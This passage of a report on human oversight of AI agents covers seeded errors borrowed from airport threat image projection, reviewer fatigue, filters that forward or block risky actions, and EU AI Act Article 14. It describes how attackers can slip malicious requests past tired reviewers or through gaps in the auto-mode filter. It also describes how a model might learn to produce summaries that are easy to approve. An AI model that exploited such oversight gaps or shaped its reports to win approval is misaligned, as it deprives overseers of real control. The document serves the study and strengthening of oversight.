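| Emails to customers | 40 | 40 | 1 | 0.1% to 11.3% | 9 June: wrong delivery date |

The upper ends of these ranges are 95% bounds of the kind used earlier, and assume that a thorough check finds any failure.

The report separates the tasks because people tend to carry trust from one to another. It shows the number of checks because "no failures" means little if nobody looked. For settings changes, it gives only the upper end of the range, since the drivers tended to focus on the optimistic figure. All counts restart when the model changes, so an update appears as a loss of evidence rather than an improvement. The last column gives a concrete example to remember, which the engineer could also use for training.

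Failures that customers report later belong in a separate list. Adding them to the results of the random checks would distort the failure rate, because most of the other unchecked changes have not been examined.

The engineer can use the upper bounds to decide which changes to read. If reading a change costs $2 and catches half of all failures, reading a settings change that could lose $100 saves at most about $1.65 on average. That is less than the reading costs, so a random sample is enough. Reading a migration that could lose $10,000 saves up to $620 on average.

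This design follows from the evidence, but nobody has tested it over months. The engineer might stop opening the report by the third month, or notice only the zero in the first row. The report also can't show which migration is faulty, so an engineer who knows that about one in 20 fails still has to find the faulty one.

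## Can the work of checking be arranged so that people still catch errors?

An engineer who knows that one migration in 20 fails still has to find the faulty one. Airport screeners have a harder version of this task, because hardly any of the bags they X-ray contain a weapon. Many airports therefore add fake threats for screeners to find. A company could similarly add deliberate errors to the agent's work that an engineer checks. It could also send the engineer fewer actions to check, or change who does the checking and how they stay in practice.

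### False threats at airports

Threat image projection (TIP) adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun, knife or other prohibited item to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports that airports typically do this to between 1% and 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and immediately learns whether it was a TIP image. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it. Otherwise, staff search the bag. A message also appears when a screener misses a TIP image (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*).

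Airports use TIP both to keep screeners alert and to test them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who catch too few false threats must retrain and pass a test before returning to the X-ray screen.

It is less clear whether TIP makes screeners better at catching real threats. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The share that screeners caught rose, but every screener had TIP, so there was no comparison group. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the pictures, since the airport replaced as few as a tenth of them each year.

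Laboratory research gives some reason for optimism. A short period in which targets were common made people more willing to report rare ones later, while constant feedback confirming that no target was present made them less willing. TIP avoids most of that feedback because it gives no message when a screener correctly passes a harmless bag. But only 2.9% of bags at this airport contained a false threat, and people in experiments missed many targets that appeared about that often.

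TIP is better established as a measure of skill. The airport also ran covert tests, in which screeners caught 79% of the real prohibited items that people tried to smuggle past the checkpoint. A screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation above average had about one and a half times the average screener's odds of catching an item. But screeners caught a larger share of false threats than of real items, so a TIP score of 90% doesn't mean a screener would catch 90% of real threats.

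In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 51 screeners rated 600 threat image projection (TIP) images, which contain false threats, and 34% seemed artificial or unrealistic. In some, a bomb passed through the solid heel of a shoe. Another 83 screeners searched the same images and found threats more easily when they lay at an odd angle to the rest of the bag. The effect was small, as the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to an estimated 12.8% without such images.

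### Why one person's score needs so much data

Hofer and Schwaninger examined whether TIP scores can be used to identify which screeners are good at their job. If they can, screeners who do well on even days of the month should also do well on odd days. Among 333 screeners of cabin baggage, the correlation between even-day and odd-day scores was only 0.33, despite seven months of data. Nearly everyone caught nearly every false threat, so luck accounted for much of the difference between their scores. For another 74 screeners, who checked hold baggage and saw harder images, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six.

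Psychologists call this kind of consistency the reliability of a test, which is different from the reliability of an agent. A value of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is chance. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 false threats per screener were enough to reach 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 for decisions about an individual, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 false threats per screener, with more needed as scores approached 100%.

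### Seeded errors in an agent's work

A seeded error is a known, harmless fault put into the work to see whether the operator catches it. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers used one per person. A company could use them continually, as airports do.

Suppose the agent asks to add an index to the orders table, but the software instead shows the engineer a test command that would delete every order more than a year old. If the engineer refuses it, the software reveals that it was a test. If the engineer approves it, nothing runs, and the software explains what they missed. The software must then show the agent's real request, which the engineer hasn't yet approved.

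Seeded errors should resemble the agent's real mistakes and fit the task, or engineers will learn to spot the seeded errors instead of the real ones. The prompt must also show engineers enough to recognize the danger, and if it doesn't, a missed error is the prompt's fault. scalex.dev found that players of its approval game disputed several commands because the risk depended on files they couldn't see.

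Seeded errors also need to vary, because practice at catching one kind of failure may not help people catch another. Some should be hard to catch, because a test that everyone passes can't reveal a decline in performance.

To keep a seed harmless, the company must make sure the faulty command can't run by any route. For reviews of finished work, it can put the fault in a copy of the code that has no access to the live database. It should also leave seeds out of the agent's failure record, or the agent will look less reliable than it is.

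The company should tell engineers that it uses seeds, roughly how often, and what happens to the results, but not when the next one will appear. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend planted errors, which they call canaries, but warn that measuring people's oversight is a form of workplace surveillance. Managers could later use the results to judge performance. Telling engineers about the seeds may also help them catch errors, since someone who knows that about one prompt in 100 is a seed has a reason to look for it.

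But the engineer may start to treat every alarming command as a test. Buser and colleagues describe a related danger at airports, where a screener may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no false threat. They recommend frequent covert tests as well as TIP. At the online shop, a colleague could occasionally put a flawed migration through the normal review process on a test copy of the database, with no message to reveal that it was a test.

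### How many seeds it takes

Suppose the engineer's true catch rate is *q*, and the company wants an estimate that is within a margin *m* of it 95% of the time. The number of seeds needed is about

*n* = 1.96² × *q*(1 − *q*) ÷ *m*².

The number is largest when *q* is 50%. For a margin of 10 percentage points, that gives 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 96 seeds.

With one seed per 100 actions and 50 actions a day, the engineer sees a seed every two days. Collecting 96 seeds takes 192 working days, or about nine months. By then the engineer's habits may have changed, and the average would not show the change.

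If ten engineers pool their results, they reach 96 seeds in about four weeks. The estimate then describes the team rather than any one member, and it needs more seeds if some engineers are much better than others. A before-and-after comparison needs roughly 100 seeds in each period, which twenty engineers could gather in two weeks per period.

Airports can score individual screeners because each one sees so many bags. In the study by Buser and colleagues, the average screener saw 345 false threats every half-year, or about 12,000 bags at a rate of 2.9%. If the airport figures for a reliability of 0.8 applied to the engineer, collecting enough seeds would take 318 to 648 working days. A company that disciplined engineers for missing a few seeds would therefore mostly be punishing bad luck. Engineers can still learn from the seeds they miss.

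The company could seed one action in 20 and have its 96 results in 38 working days. But the engineer would then see two or three seeds a day, each of which takes time, and faults would be much more common than usual. If the company later stopped seeding, the measured catch rate might no longer apply.

### Sending the engineer fewer actions

Seeds add work for someone who may already have too many prompts to read. The 2026 paper *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effect clear.

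A software filter could send the engineer only the most suspicious actions. Whether this helps depends on how many dangerous actions it forwards and how much better the engineer does with fewer prompts. Suppose the engineer catches 17% of dangerous actions when fresh and 5% after many prompts, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment. If the filter forwards a share *f* of the dangerous actions and lets the rest run, it beats showing everything when

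0.17 × *f* > 0.05,

which means that *f* must exceed about 29%.

| Arrangement | Dangerous actions the engineer sees | Caught among those seen | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show everything | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Filter forwards 20% | 20% | 17% | 3.4% |
| Filter forwards 29% | 29% | 17% | 5% |
| Filter forwards 89% | 89% | 17% | 15% |

The calculation assumes that an engineer who sees every prompt is tired all day. If they instead catch 17% of the dangerous actions in the first 50 of 200 prompts and 5% in the rest, they catch 8% overall, and the filter must forward 47% of dangerous actions to match that. An engineer with only 50 prompts a day might hardly tire. A filter would then do harm, because the engineer would have no chance to catch the dangerous actions it failed to forward. The two catch rates are also uncertain because they come from different testers.

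Another assumption is that the dangerous actions the filter forwards are as easy to recognise as the rest. They may be easier to catch because dangerous actions are no longer rare among those the engineer sees. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, and the filter forwards 9 of them along with 40 harmless ones. Nearly one in five of the actions the engineer sees is then dangerous, instead of one in 1,000. If this raised the catch rate to 45%, as in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues where half the requests were unsafe, the filter would need to forward only about 11% of the dangerous actions.

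*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who tires. The reviewer judges a set number of actions perfectly, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer could judge 25 actions before tiring, sending all 125 for review let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% let 42% through. An attacker could exploit the fatigue by hiding a malicious request among harmless ones. When the filter that selects actions for review forwarded 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless requests gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it forwarded 26%, the attack kept failing until there were about 100 harmless requests.

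As Turan acknowledges, these results follow from the assumed pattern of fatigue, which nobody has measured in people who review agents. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports a similar simulation in which the best policy changed with the fatigue settings. It concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining prompts are the ones that matter.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports the one test with real people. In it, 34 people approved or refused all 18 actions of a simulated agent, while 44 others had a filter that showed them only ten, including all seven that exceeded the user's instructions. People with the filter blocked 54% of those seven actions and people without it blocked 60%, a difference that could be due to chance. So removing eight harmless prompts didn't help, but 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone.

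A third group of 35 people wrote rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts each. They blocked only 40% of the overreaching actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was already at work. With a "never" rule, the engineer doesn't have to recognise the danger while busy with other work.

### Letting the filter block

A filter that catches most dangerous actions loses much of its value if it forwards them to someone who approves 83% of them. In the table, forwarding 89% of dangerous actions for review stops only 15% of all dangerous actions, whereas blocking them automatically would stop the full 89%.

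Anthropic's auto mode mostly responds to risky actions by blocking them. The agent then looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals. To send secrets outside the company, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which takes more thought than clicking to approve. Auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

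Blocking has a drawback too, because the filter sometimes stops work the engineer wants. Other designs interrupt users more when the stakes are higher. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes OpenAI's Operator, an agent that asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required users to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone.

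A company can also ask people to approve larger units of work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products in which users approve a plan instead of each step. People seem more willing to question plans than individual steps, since Claude Code users reject 39% of plans. But an agent can carry out a sound plan incorrectly, so risky steps still need their own check.

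### What is lost when software decides the rest

When a filter lets an action through, nobody checks it before it runs. If the filter can't detect a certain kind of fault, it will miss it every time, and an attacker who finds the gap can use it repeatedly. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with invented cases for two weeks. Anthropic strengthened the filter in response, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The invented cases were harder than those in ordinary work, but real attackers will also look for the remaining gaps.

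The engineer, seeing only one action in 200, also loses track of the agent's ordinary work. They may not know which tables it changed that morning, and may need to know that to judge the next request. They also can't estimate how often the agent fails, because the filter chose which actions they see. Reading a random sample of one in 50 actions after they have run would let the engineer estimate the failure rate and recover some of the missing context.

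The company should also test the filter with seeds. These tests take none of the engineer's time, so the company could run thousands in an afternoon to find out whether the filter forwards more than the required 29%. The results would apply only to the kinds of danger in the seeds. Faults that look authorised, such as a mistake inside a migration that the engineer requested, need separate tests.

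The filter should account for the possible loss from an action as well as how suspicious it looks. By the earlier threshold for checking, an ordinary-looking migration that could cost $200,000 may deserve the engineer's time more than a strange command that could cost $20.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi think the problem is more fundamental than the number of prompts. They argue that a supervisor needs attention, judgement and knowledge of the task, and that long use of AI weakens all three. They summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer", which applies Bainbridge's irony to agents.

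They also describe a feedback loop that begins when a tired supervisor approves fluent, confident summaries without checking them. If a developer treats those approvals as signs of success and trains the next model on them, that model may learn to produce summaries that are easy to approve. Its supervisors would then check even less. The step from approvals to training is speculative. A developer could break the loop by independently checking a sample of approved actions.

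The evidence that supervision itself causes harm is also mixed. Testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but some colonoscopy studies found no loss of skill after months or years with AI. Many of the studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite are about people who had AI do work for them, such as writing essays. An engineer who works out what each migration will do before approving it may keep more skill than one who approves migrations without checking them.

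Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns pages for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that its supervisor must authorise and understand as part of a longer plan. A second objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but point out that a tired reader may not use them, and that no display can give someone the expertise they lack. Others expect agents to become so well aligned with their users' wishes that nobody will need to supervise them. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated.

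Their remedies come mostly from other kinds of work.

| Proposal | Where the evidence comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Airport screening, over four years | A valid measure of skill, with an uncertain effect on it |
| Planned friction, such as deciding before seeing the AI's advice | One online session about meals | People followed less wrong advice |
| Enforced breaks | An hour of simulated baggage screening | Less stress, but no better detection |
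| Rotation between automated and manual work | A flight simulator | People noticed more failures afterwards |
| Separate reviewers | Laboratory searches in pairs | No improvement in finding rare targets |
| Practice without AI | Aviation guidance and studies of pilots | Unused skills fade, but the right amount of practice is unknown |

None of these studies followed people who supervised agents for months. The proposals are reasonable to try, and a company that adopts one can use deliberately planted errors to test whether its engineers catch more mistakes.

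### Rotation and separate reviewers

To support rotation, Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy. Participants in a flight simulator missed many failures of an automated monitoring task. Some then did the task by hand for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they noticed more of its failures than participants who had never taken over. The engineer could similarly spend one morning a week making changes by hand. The experiment tested only the period right after manual control, so it can't show how long the benefit would last.

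Rotation can also mean handing supervision to a colleague. This gives the engineer a rest, but the colleague needs time to learn what the agent has been doing. Bainbridge's control-room operators arrived early for the same reason. If an agent is halfway through a long migration, changing supervisors may be riskier than leaving a tired one in place.

Role separation means that someone who doesn't benefit from an agent's work approves it. An engineer with a deadline has a reason to let a doubtful migration through, but a colleague from another team doesn't, unless the company judges that colleague by how many changes they approve.

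If two reviewers each catch half of all faults and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 75%. But an unclear prompt can mislead both, and each may check less carefully because the other is checking too. The second reviewer therefore needs different evidence, such as the result of running the migration on a copy of the database, and should reach a judgement before hearing the first reviewer's.

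### Practice without the agent

Airlines have long worried that automation will erode pilots' skills. In a 2013 safety alert, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights, for example when the workload is low, and to emphasise manual flying in training. The advice also suits people who work with agents. The engineer could make some routine changes by hand on quiet days, when a slow or clumsy attempt does little harm.

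But the Boeing 747 pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested still flew well by hand. They were weaker at navigation and diagnosis. An engineer who only practises typing database commands might similarly keep the skill that matters least. A better exercise is to give the engineer a damaged copy of the database without saying what is wrong, and have them find the cause and restore the missing orders.

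No study shows how often the engineer should do this. In the 1971 experiment, pilots' memory of procedures deteriorated within four months without flying, so a yearly exercise is probably too rare. The cases should vary. The exercise would also show whether anyone at the company can still take over from the agent.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the way it is used. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and ignore, override or stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must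 separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

The provider can build the oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the customer to adopt. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses in this group. For high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope,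 a trade association. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the delay did not change the human oversight obligations themselves.

The agent that maintains the online shop's database probably doesn't count as high-risk, but an agent that ranked the shop's job applicants probably would.

Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that people must catch. A warning alone did little to help the students who worked with the diagnostic aid, yet a provider might try to satisfy the part about automation bias by putting one on the screen. To test its oversight, a company could plant errors in the agent's ranking of job applications, such as placing a qualified candidate last, and count how many its recruiters notice.
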